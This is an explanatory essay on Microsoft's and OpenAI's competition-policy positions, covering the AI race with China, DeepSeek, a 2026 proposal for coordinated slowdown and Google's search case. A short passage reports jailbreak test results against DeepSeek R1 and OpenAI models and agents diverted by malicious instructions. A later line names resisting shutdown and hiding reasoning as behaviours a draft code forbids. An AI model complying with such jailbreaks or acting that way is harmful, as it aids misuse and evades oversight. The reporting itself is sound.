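# Microsoft and OpenAI on competition policy, scale and the AI race with China

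## The race argument and Brad Smith's January 2025 essay

Microsoft and OpenAI are two of the most important American AI companies. Microsoft sells software such as Windows and Office and rents out computing power through its cloud service, Azure. Its *FY27 Q1* results report revenue of $92.3 billion in the quarter to September 2026, with Azure growing 48% from a year earlier. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the main hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the foundation models behind it, which are large AI models that many other products run on. Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI and a major supplier of its compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

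In 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI told the US government that American AI must grow fast to stay ahead of China. That can sound like a request for leniency from competition authorities, but whether either company asked for it depends on what its executives wrote and said.

Competition policy is the set of laws and government actions that aim to keep markets open to rivals. In the United States, its core is antitrust law, which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce. Its two main tools are merger review and action against abuse of a dominant position, which American lawyers call monopolisation. Companies must notify the authorities of large acquisitions before completing them, and the authorities can go to court to stop a deal that would substantially lessen competition, or let it through on conditions. A company may lawfully hold most of a market if it got there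 with a better product, but it breaks the law when it uses its power to shut rivals out, for example through exclusive contracts or by tying one product to another. Size alone is not illegal, so a company can build a data centre with its own money without a competition authority's permission, though it may well need permission to buy a rival.

The race argument is the claim that competition with China is a reason to go easier on large American AI companies. Written out, it needs four premises:

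1. It matters a great deal whether the United States or China leads in AI.
2. Scale decides who leads, scale being the size of a company's spending, compute, data and customer base.
3. Antitrust action makes American companies smaller or slows their growth.
4. What the country gains in the race is worth more than what it loses through weaker competition at home.

The conclusion follows only if all of these premises hold. Someone can accept that the race matters and that scale decides it and still favour strict enforcement, for instance because several mid-sized American companies might together build more than one giant would. The meaning of "scale" can also easily shift between the total that American companies spend and the size of the largest company, and antitrust law bears much more directly on the latter.

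### "The Golden Opportunity for American AI"

Microsoft makes its case most fully in *The golden opportunity for American AI*, an essay that Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, published on 3 January 2025. The technology news site GeekWire noted that this was the first day of a new Congress and two weeks before Donald Trump's second term began. Smith writes with the incoming administration in mind and praises Trump's 2019 executive order on AI several times.

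Smith calls AI "the electricity of our age". The comparison draws on the economic idea of a general-purpose technology, an invention that raises productivity across the whole economy. He recounts three industrial revolutions, each with technologies of this kind: steam and ironworking in Britain, electricity and machine tools in the United States, and chips and software in the late twentieth century. In his account, America rose to economic leadership because it used electricity throughout its industry. He expects AI to be the next such technology, and he wants the United States to spread it widely at home and abroad.

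Smith's programme has three parts. The first is technology and infrastructure. He writes that Microsoft was on track to invest about $80 billion in fiscal 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025) in data centres that train AI models and run AI and cloud applications, more than half of it in the United States. The second is skills. He compares training people in AI to the apprenticeships that spread ironworking and the land-grant colleges that supplied mechanical engineers, and says Microsoft would train 2.5 million Americans in 2025.

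The third part covers exports and introduces the subject of China. Microsoft had announced plans to invest more than $35 billion in 14 countries within three years. It was also working with G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, to bring data centres to Kenya, and with the investment firms BlackRock and MGX on a fund of up to $100 billion.

Smith bases his warning on the history of telecommunications equipment. Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia made the early products and defined the international standards. Huawei then invested in innovation, China's government subsidised Huawei's sales, especially in developing countries, and its equipment became the backbone of many national networks. By 2020 the first Trump administration was treating Huawei's 5G products as a security problem. Smith sees early signs that China wants to repeat this with AI, by offering developing countries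 subsidised chips and promising to build local data centres. He writes that a country that standardises on China's platform will probably keep relying on it. He also argues that because technology markets have "potential network effects", the contest for influence abroad "likely will be won by the fastest first mover".

Smith asks fairly little of Washington. He wants more money for basic research, through the National Science Foundation and universities, and a national strategy for AI skills. He also wants a "pragmatic" export control policy that would keep AI chips secure in trusted data centres while letting American companies expand quickly and supply allied countries reliably. He does not want the government to match Chinese subsidies, though he allows some role for development banks and foreign aid in poorer countries. Above all, he writes, the government must not hold American companies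 back with "heavy-handed regulations".

Smith never says which regulations he means. His next sentence says the country "instead" needs to make its export controls pragmatic, so he probably mainly means export rules. The essay never uses the words "antitrust" or "merger", and it speaks favorably of competition. Smith writes that Microsoft's success "depends on a broad and competitive technology ecosystem", and he counts the company's longstanding competitors as part of it.

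### What a reader has to add

Smith plainly holds that the race matters. He writes of "the essential race with China" and builds a third of his programme around it.

The race argument depends on a broader claim about scale than the one Smith makes. He thinks China will struggle to match what American companies and capital markets can invest, and he mentions Google and Amazon as well as Microsoft, so his point is about the combined spending of many investors. A reader can reasonably add that only very large companies can put $80 billion a year into data centres, but Smith does not say so, and he credits American leadership to companies "of all sizes".

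Smith doesn't say whether antitrust action holds companies back, and he never weighs the race against the harm from weaker competition at home. Readers who find the race argument in the essay are adding both steps themselves, probably by taking "heavy-handed regulations" to include antitrust enforcement. The phrase is loose enough to allow that reading, but nothing else in the essay supports it. Smith didn't ask for looser merger rules, though a change of administration would have been a natural time to do so. But the FTC was investigating Microsoft at the time, which gave the company a good reason to keep its views on antitrust out of a public essay.

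### Network effects cut both ways

A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable as more people use it. Smith does not explain how this would work for AI abroad, but the mechanism is easy to infer. After a government chooses an American cloud, local developers learn its tools and write applications for it, and those applications attract more customers. If a cheaper rival appears, customers have to rewrite software and retrain staff to switch. The result is lock-in, which means that customers find it too costly or difficult to leave a supplier.

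The Huawei precedent fits this story badly. By Smith's own account, the Western companies entered the market first and set the standards, but still lost ground to a later entrant with subsidised prices. Becoming bigger did not save them either. Alcatel and Lucent merged in 2006, and Nokia took over the combined company ten years later. Smith could answer that Huawei was first in the countries that mattered, those with little modern equipment of any kind. That is a fair point, but the precedent then mostly shows the effect of subsidies and how hard it is to remove equipment once a country depends on it.

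Competition authorities treat network effects as a reason for vigilance. In the best-known American case, against Microsoft, a federal appeals court in 2001 upheld the finding that an "applications barrier to entry" protected Windows. Users wanted the operating system with the most programs, programmers wrote for the one with the most users, and a newcomer had neither. The court also held that Microsoft had broken the law to preserve its monopoly. The Merger Guidelines that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in December 2023 list network effects among the barriers that can entrench a dominant company. Enforcers have reason to look early because a court order issued years after such a market has settled on one supplier rarely brings back the lost rivals.

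Smith's case for moving fast abroad therefore depends on American platforms being hard for a country like Kenya to leave. American customers, such as a hospital in Ohio, presumably face the same difficulty, so an enforcer could cite it as a reason for early scrutiny at home.

A good reply for Microsoft, although Smith has not put it this way, is that the lock-in that concerns him is between national systems, and companies can still compete inside each one. A country that builds on American technology can still choose between Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and then between many models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has since offered some evidence for the part about models. On the July 2026 earnings call, he said that Azure offered more than 11,000 models and that the number of customers building with models from several providers had grown fivefold since the start of the year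 (Microsoft, 2026). In Microsoft's new design, he said, "every model is substitutable". Three months later, in the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he said that customers should want Anthropic and OpenAI to compete for their work "not once a quarter, but for every task". Anyone who thinks that one country's technology will become entrenched in much of the developing world whatever happens may also prefer the technology that American courts can reach.

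The reply is more convincing for models than for the rest of the business. Nadella's design keeps what he calls the "harness, context, memory" separate from the model, so that customers can change models and keep everything else. He says this leaves customers in control, and for models it probably does. But in October he also described Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as "the new OS for work", with customers' documents, emails and meetings underneath it. If a company keeps all of this with Microsoft, being able to change models does little to help it leave, and an authority worried about lock-in would look first at where that material is kept.

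Easy substitution also weakens the claim about first movers. If customers can change models from one task to the next, a good Chinese model can displace an American one at any time, and arriving first matters less. Smith's argument is stronger for chips and data centres, because buyers commit to them for years.

### Smith's later statements

Smith took the same case to Congress in the spring. Smith, in *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee of 8 May 2025, repeats the passages on network effects and Huawei almost word for word. His requests are more detailed than in January:

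- a lead federal agency and predictable timelines for construction permits
- training for electricians, of whom he thinks the country will need half a million more within a decade
- more federal money for research
- government data in a form that AI developers can use
- an end to the numerical caps on exports of AI chips in a rule from January 2025, which put countries such as Switzerland, India and Israel in a second tier

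Smith comes close to discussing competition policy in two passages. He tells the senators that AI leadership requires success by many companies, "Big Tech" and "Little Tech" alike. He says the tensions between them "deserve attention", but that people often overlook how much they depend on each other. He also argues that open government data would help startups and universities train models, creating a "more competitive and inclusive AI ecosystem". Taken at face value, his remarks do not suggest that the country should rely on a few giant companies. He seems aware in both passages that people worry about concentration, but he does not mention antitrust law in either.

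In July 2025 Smith spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank on whose board he sits. In the transcript, CSIS's *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025), he calls telecommunications equipment "the cautionary tale" and says that Chinese subsidies drove American and European suppliers of 4G and 5G equipment out of practically all of Africa. He says American companies have to reach the rest of the world first. He also says that when he joined Microsoft 32 years earlier, its only capital spending was on offices and employees' computers, and that the industry is now "enormously capital-intensive". An antitrust lawyer would consider that a barrier to entry, since few newcomers can raise tens of billions of dollars, but antitrust did not come up. Smith instead discusses what it means for poorer countries, which he thinks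 will need development finance to get AI at all.

By early 2026 Smith was more worried about Chinese prices and readier to call for public money. In January he told the *Financial Times* that international development banks should invest to stop China from extending its lead in emerging markets, according to heise's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets*. OODA Loop's *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* quotes him from the same interview as saying that China, "unlike a year ago", had a competitive open-source model, and increasingly more than one. In February he told CNBC that companies would have to compete with Chinese subsidies "with the support of our governments", according to TechRadar's *I do think we always have to think about, maybe even worry*. That support could in principle include lenient merger review, but the exchange was about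 subsidies. Nadella sounded calmer. When CNN asked him in July whether a cheap new Chinese model would give China the advantage, he said trust would matter more than price, according to The News International's *Trust, not price, will decide US-China AI race* (2026).

Smith's comments in 2026 suggest that his complaint in January 2025 was about how governments regulate, rather than regulation as such. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk. Smith thought the government was right to act but had no suitable tool, and he described the result as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on U.S. AI policy*, that governments should not be heavy-handed but should "have enough of a touch" to do what is necessary. In October he told the BBC that washing machines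 face more safety rules than AI does, and he called for global rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*. These would include an emergency brake and incident reports, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*.

The reported remarks from 2026 concern subsidies, export controls and safety, not antitrust. That omission is weak evidence of what Microsoft wants from competition authorities, because companies usually argue such matters directly with the authorities, to whom Microsoft also had to defend its partnership with OpenAI.

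### Microsoft's spending since the essay

The $80 billion in Smith's essay is now well out of date. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, forecast capital spending of about $170 billion for the calendar year. The company spent more than $40 billion, half the essay's annual figure, in a single quarter.

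| Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $80 billion (Smith, January 2025) | July 2024 to June 2025 | Data centres for AI and cloud services |
| About $175 billion (forecast, July 2026) | Calendar 2026 | All capital spending, with finance leases but without operating leases |
| About $170 billion (forecast, October 2026) | Calendar 2026 | Same as the July forecast |
| $45.2 billion | July to September 2026 | Same as the July forecast |

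Annual spending has roughly doubled, but these figures do not support a more precise growth rate. The essay's figure is for a fiscal year and covers only data centres, while the later ones cover the whole company. Microsoft also counts finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, as capital spending, but excludes operating leases, which they treat more like rent. In July 2026 it began to assume that its data centres will last 25 years instead of 15, which moves more of its future leases into the operating category and lowered its spending forecast. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) reported that the forecast was below Wall Street's estimates, although Microsoft said its plans had not changed. Higher memory and storage prices, by contrast, raise spending without adding capacity.

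Microsoft grew this much under the existing antitrust laws, and the FTC was investigating it for at least part of that time. This is evidence against the premise that antitrust action keeps American AI companies small, at least for the kind of enforcement Microsoft has faced so far. Its executives cite other limits on the company's growth. In 2025, Smith cited electricity, permits and a shortage of electricians. Hood attributed the lower forecast of October 2026 to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, and said that demand still exceeded supply.

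Tougher action could have a larger effect, particularly if it reached the long contracts that help to pay for the data centres. Herrera reports that Anthropic alone has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's compute between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. A competition authority can examine a contract like that one, although Microsoft does not need its approval to build data centres.

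## OpenAI's Economic Blueprint and its AI Action Plan submission

On 13 January 2025, ten days after Smith's essay, OpenAI published *AI in America* (2025), fifteen pages of proposals that it calls its Economic Blueprint. The paper begins with the history of the car. Europeans invented it, but Britain held back its industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of each car with a flag and capped speeds at four miles an hour. American officials built better roads and removed obstacles for drivers, and the country became the centre of the world's car industry. OpenAI wants the federal government to do the same for AI.

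The history supports OpenAI's argument less than it seems to. Parliament wrote the 1865 act for steam engines on roads, twenty years before Karl Benz built his first petrol car, and lifted the restrictions in 1896, before anyone mass-produced cars. OpenAI also leaves out that a group of established American carmakers used the patent of a lawyer called George Selden to demand royalties from newcomers, until Ford defeated them in court in 1911. The history of the American car industry could equally be used to argue for keeping a young market open to competitors.

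OpenAI uses the analogy with cars mainly to argue for preemption, which means federal law that overrides state law on the same matter. Companies that volunteer to test their large language models with federal agencies would be exempt from state rules on the risks those agencies handle. States would remain "laboratories for democracy", for instance by trying out AI in education and healthcare. The analogy only partly supports this proposal, because the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles but states still license drivers and set speed limits.

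OpenAI estimates that $175 billion in global funds is waiting to be invested in AI projects, and writes that if the United States does not attract the money, it will flow to projects backed by China. OpenAI does not explain why these are the only two options, since investors could also choose Europe or the Gulf, or put their money into something other than AI. The sum is also less significant than it may have seemed in January 2025, because Microsoft alone now expects to spend about as much in 2026.

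### Competition in the Blueprint

OpenAI praises competition throughout. Its first principle for "democratic AI" is "a free market promoting free and fair competition that drives innovation". It also wants the government to choose disclosure rules that protect trade secrets and promote market competition. These statements commit OpenAI to very little, since a company that wanted looser merger rules could also endorse them.

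OpenAI also wants the government to assure developers that their models may learn from publicly available information, and to make more information available "through competition policy and public sector investment". The investment probably means digitising government records, which OpenAI proposes on the next page. OpenAI never explains the role of competition policy. The most natural reading is that authorities would make companies with large stores of data, such as the owner of a dominant search engine, share them with rivals. That would mean more antitrust action, in line with OpenAI's direct requests to competition authorities. But the phrase may just be loose drafting, because the proposals that follow include no competition measure.

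OpenAI updated the Blueprint on 20 February, according to a note on the announcement page (OpenAI, 2025). The February version of *AI in America* (OpenAI, 2025) adds proposals on training and education, such as wider use of tax-favoured savings plans for people training as electricians or technicians, and faster purchasing of AI tools by schools. The sentences on competition are identical in both versions.

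Both versions close with a request for public money. OpenAI writes that private markets may not fund enough infrastructure, so the government should promise to buy some of what new projects produce and make borrowing cheaper through credit enhancements such as guarantees. These measures would help American AI companies grow without any change to antitrust law.

### The Action Plan submission

Two months later OpenAI turned the Blueprint into a formal request. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan, and Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, replied on 13 March. His requests fall into five groups:

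- preemption: a voluntary partnership with the federal government that shields participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable foundation models
- export controls: easier sales to most countries, no access for China and its close allies, and coordinated bans abroad on Huawei's chips
- copyright: freedom to train models on copyrighted works under fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission
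- infrastructure: purchase guarantees, loans, tax credits, faster permits and new transmission lines
- government adoption: quicker security approval and purchasing of AI tools by federal agencies

Lehane's case on state laws and copyright follows the same reasoning as the race argument. In both areas, he argues, domestic laws slow American companies while Chinese ones escape them, so Washington should relax those laws. He counts 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and says that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. On copyright, he writes that if Chinese developers can train on any data and Americans cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". Lehane could have extended this reasoning to merger control, but he asks for no relief from antitrust law.

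Lehane asks for preemption only of rules on "frontier model security", and his example is SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The request does not extend to state antitrust laws, though preemption could in principle reach them.

Where Lehane does discuss company size, he sides with the smaller companies. He writes that data centres are expensive, particularly for "newcomers seeking to compete against established hyperscalers with vast resources". He also wants federal agencies to buy from frontier labs and "not just their legacy IT providers", which presumably include Microsoft. OpenAI was an unusual newcomer, because it had announced in January that it and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on data centres through a venture called Stargate. The complaint still has some merit, since a hyperscaler can pay for much of its building from profits, while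 OpenAI has to raise the money. Lehane proposes public capital for companies that have less of their own, and does not ask the government to restrain the hyperscalers.

### Checking the claims about DeepSeek

Lehane's main evidence that the race is close is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. He thinks R1 is "at best on par with several US models", but takes it as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He compares DeepSeek to Huawei, arguing that the Chinese government could compel either company to tamper with products that run critical infrastructure, and could use the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure finance abroad, to press developing countries to adopt the companies' products.

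Lehane describes DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". Anyone can download R1, so it is freely available, but he gives no evidence of a subsidy or of state control. DeepSeek's known backer is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, so it is reasonable to worry about pressure from Beijing, but that is true of any Chinese company and does not amount to a subsidy.

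Lehane also says that users give up their privacy. People who use DeepSeek's own app do send their data to servers in China, but a hospital can run the downloaded model on its own computers without sending data anywhere.

He links to a test by Cisco, the network equipment company, to support the claim that DeepSeek's models more readily help with crimes. Cisco's researchers tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 with a technique for getting around safeguards, and all 50 succeeded. In the same test, the technique worked 86% of the time on OpenAI's own GPT-4o and 26% on its o1-preview. The success rates for the two OpenAI models differed much more than those for GPT-4o and R1.

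US government tests support Lehane better. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The centre belongs to a department that promotes American AI, but it is hard to attribute differences this large to bias. It also found the American models ahead on almost every measure of performance, which does not suggest that the lead had nearly gone.

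### Two readings of DeepSeek

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. In a February 2025 *New York Times* essay, she argued that American technology giants had become vulnerable to Chinese rivals because they faced too little competition at home. She pointed to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google's researchers invented it in 2017, but independent companies showed what it could do. Khan recommended continuing to enforce antitrust law and being wary when large companies cite the race with China to ask for protection.

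The main support for her reading is that DeepSeek seems to have needed so few resources. The company put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, at under $6 million. The true cost was far higher, because that figure excludes earlier research, salaries and chip purchases, but DeepSeek was still a small lab with restricted access to American chips. If such a lab can come close to the leaders, scale may matter less than the race argument requires.

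A defender of scale can reply that catching up costs less than going first. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's earlier models that the approach worked, and OpenAI said at the time that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. Lehane also writes in the submission that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. A cheap model arriving a few months after an expensive one is therefore roughly what one would expect.

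Another reply is that DeepSeek's success shows the market is already open. If a small lab can catch up this cheaply, the giants' position cannot be very secure. Khan could answer that DeepSeek grew up in China, where no American giant could buy it or control its access to cloud computing. OpenAI's history gives some support to both sides. It beat Google to a popular chatbot as an outsider, but with billions of dollars from Microsoft.

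R1 is good evidence that a small lab can catch up, but weak evidence on whether one could take the lead. If small labs can catch up, Khan has reason to doubt the value of protecting the largest companies, but it does not follow that breaking them up would speed up American AI.

### What a merger would add

Lehane's submission also gives a way to estimate the benefit of extra size. The first of his "scaling principles" is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If a tenfold increase in resources counts as one step, then multiplying resources by any number adds the base-10 logarithm of that number in steps. When two equal labs merge, the combined lab has twice the resources of either one. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.30, so the merger adds about 0.30 of a step.

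The second principle, on falling costs, can be used to convert steps into time. If costs fall tenfold a year, a lab with a constant budget gains one step every 12 months by waiting, so a gain of 0.30 of a step equals about 3.6 months of waiting.

| Merger | Resources grow by a factor of | Gain in steps | Equivalent wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab and a rival one tenth its size | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.5 months |
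| Two equal labs | 2 | 0.30 | 3.6 months |
| Three equal labs | 3 | 0.48 | 5.7 months |
| Ten equal labs | 10 | 1 | 12 months |

The months are only illustrative, because Lehane's cost principle is about using models, not training them. His own example also implies a faster fall in cost. He says the price per token (a short piece of text) dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is about 40-fold a year, and at that rate a doubling corresponds to a little over two months.

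OpenAI has a reply in the same passage, where Lehane writes that the value of each equal gain in intelligence rises "super-exponentially", so a fraction of a step could be worth a great deal. Suppose that each step multiplies the value of a lab's work by a factor *g*. Merging two equal labs then multiplies that value by *g* to the power of 0.30. Two separate labs whose work does not overlap are together worth twice as much as one, so a merger adds value only when *g* is greater than ten.

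If value rises super-exponentially, *g* grows with every step and eventually passes ten. In practice, labs duplicate much of each other's work, which lowers the threshold, but rivalry makes both labs work harder, which raises it. Lehane presents the steep rise as OpenAI's belief and gives no figures for it. He uses it to argue for more investment in AI, which can come from many companies, and does not suggest that any should merge.

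### Electricity

By September 2025 OpenAI was giving more weight to another measure of the race, electricity capacity. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) reports that China added 429 gigawatts in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States had none. In a filing the following month, OpenAI (2025) said the United States had added 51 gigawatts in 2024 and called electricity "a strategic asset".

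The gap is very large, but the comparison overstates it somewhat. More than four fifths of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated power, and most of the electricity will go to uses other than AI.

OpenAI's requests in the September paper follow from this shortage. The company wants faster permits, federal loans for new kinds of power plant and loan guarantees for companies that buy American-made chips. It also wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give some orders priority over others, to secure turbines and transformers. The paper contains no request about antitrust law, and looser merger rules would do little to speed up deliveries of this equipment.

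### Antitrust relief for slowing down

Antitrust relief did come up a year later, but for the opposite purpose. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading labs to cooperate on slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

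The legal difficulty comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab may slow its own research, but if it agrees with its rivals that all of them will slow down, customers lose the improvements that competition would have produced, much as they lose when a cartel limits output. Good intentions do not make such an agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. Companies that only agree on a safety standard are in a stronger position, because courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition.

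Amodei wrote that the government should mediate or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

OpenAI took two positions within days of each other. It asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could break antitrust law, according to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. These positions are compatible if he meant work that is already lawful, such as better testing, but harder to reconcile if he meant an agreement on pace. Waiting for Congress might have taken a long time anyway. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings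 belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

OpenAI has wanted a single federal framework since the Blueprint. Its support for a slowdown is harder to reconcile with Lehane's 2025 warning that burdensome rules would help China overtake the United States. Altman answers that "pacing is not stopping" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). That is fair, but the American lead was already narrowing and would narrow faster if only the Americans slowed down.

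On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok and want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, seek an injunction and treble damages, meaning three times the loss.

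The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They also cite Lehane, who said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They sensibly accept that the companies may ask Congress for an exemption, since American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition.

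The plaintiffs' hardest task is probably to show that the labs agreed on pace. Several executives can endorse the same idea in public without promising each other anything, and Lehane's remark does not establish what the labs had worked on. The plaintiffs also need to show a loss, but they sued only six days after the essay, when a slowdown would hardly have had time to make any product worse. The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The best available guide to OpenAI's view is therefore Altman's statement from before the suit that the labs can begin this work without an exemption.

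AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from new competitors. The request has met resistance in Washington. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and said efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse".

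How fair these criticisms are depends on how broad the exemption would be. Amodei's narrow waiver would let labs discuss safety, for example by comparing test results. A broad one could let the leading companies decide together how fast the whole field moves, with no outside check on whether safety was the reason. However, if only the leading companies slowed down, smaller rivals would have a chance to catch up, which weakens the suspicion that the leaders want to protect their position. That suspicion is more plausible if the same companies also obtain rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

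Microsoft is not a defendant. During the same days, it published a draft code of conduct that bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Nadella also backed the use of evaluators (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid 'Slowdown' Debate*). Microsoft can do both without an agreement with any competitor, so it doesn't need a waiver.

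## OpenAI's competition complaints about larger rivals

On 24 September 2025, six months after OpenAI's Action Plan submission, its representatives asked for help against bigger companies at a meeting in Brussels with the office of Teresa Ribera, the European Commissioner in charge of competition policy. They discussed competition policy and the Digital Markets Act, an EU law with special rules for the largest online platforms. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets* quotes the Commission's minutes of the meeting.

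According to the minutes, OpenAI described difficulties competing with "entrenched companies" in markets "from cloud computing to app developments". It asked regulators for "continued vigilance and timely action" to keep large platforms from locking in their customers, and said "access to key data is essential".

No company other than OpenAI appears in the minutes. The names Google, Microsoft and Apple come from an unnamed source who spoke to Bloomberg. They appear in the first sentence of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025), and other outlets soon repeated them in headlines. The source may well be right, but according to *OpenAI flags competition concerns to EU regulators* (Singh, 2025), OpenAI itself said only that its arguments mirrored its public statements, particularly those on the antitrust cases against Google. OpenAI did not file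 a formal complaint, which the Commission would have had to pursue or reject with reasons.

Ribera said in March 2026 that she was examining the whole AI stack, from chatbots and training data to cloud computing. She was due to meet Sam Altman that month, on the same day as the heads of Google and Meta, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust chief meets Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon CEOs amidst AI scrutiny* (2026). In April the Commission published its first review of the Digital Markets Act and saw no need to amend it for AI. The act already lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but the Commission has never designated one (Constantin, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, 2026).

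### How an incumbent could hold back a rival

OpenAI explained its position in a newsletter on 5 August, a few weeks before the meeting. OpenAI's *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025) proposes three remedies, aimed mainly at Google: open distribution, open data, and standard interfaces that let any AI model work with any platform. The table shows how they apply to the layers of technology an AI company depends on.

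| Layer | How an incumbent could hold back an AI rival | What OpenAI wants |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Bundle its own models with services that customers already use, or give them better terms on compute | No exclusive or self-favouring deals |
| Operating system and browser | Make its own assistant the default, or pay device makers to do so | Users choose their assistant |
| App store | Charge rivals commission, or keep some device functions for its own apps | Interfaces that let any model connect to apps |
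| Search data | Give only its own AI the search index and user data | Share the data, or stop using it for its own AI alone |

OpenAI itself explains the problem for operating systems, browsers and search. The minutes mention cloud computing and app development without explaining how the problem arises there, and OpenAI does not discuss app stores in the newsletter, so the table's account of how those two layers work is an inference.

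Search data consists of an index, which is a copy of the web organised for fast lookup, and a record of which results people click. The clicks help a search engine rank pages, better rankings attract more users, and more users produce more clicks. A language model has little information about events after its training, so a chatbot needs search results to answer questions about the news or today's prices. A lab without a good index has to buy results, usually from a company with its own chatbot. OpenAI has relied on Microsoft's Bing.

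### The Google search case

OpenAI has had its greatest influence in the American case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had unlawfully monopolised general search. The Justice Department had argued that Google's distribution contracts deprived rivals of the scale they needed to improve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

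The court then held a second trial, on remedies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that the previous summer, after problems with its existing supplier, OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results and Google had refused. He said that ChatGPT was still years away from answering 80% of queries with its own search technology, and that access to Google's data would help OpenAI build a better product faster. He also said OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome, Google's browser, if the court forced a sale.

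On 2 September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share index data and user interaction data with qualified competitors, and to supply them with search results for five years, as AEI's *Google avoids breakup but faces new data sharing requirements* explains. He also banned exclusive distribution contracts, including those for Google's Gemini chatbot. But he let Google keep Chrome, which he believed it had not used to break the law, and continue paying partners such as Apple.

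OpenAI therefore got much of what it wanted on data and less on distribution. But Google has to provide only a one-time snapshot of its index, at marginal cost, according to Fortune's *The Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one big reason* (2025). A snapshot can help a lab start its own index, but it soon goes out of date, so the supply of live results probably matters more to a chatbot. On 31 October OpenAI told the judge that Google's proposed terms for the snapshot and the live results were ambiguous and would cause disputes and delay, according to MLex's *OpenAI raises concerns over Google's proposed fix to US search monopoly* (2025). Google appealed in January 2026.

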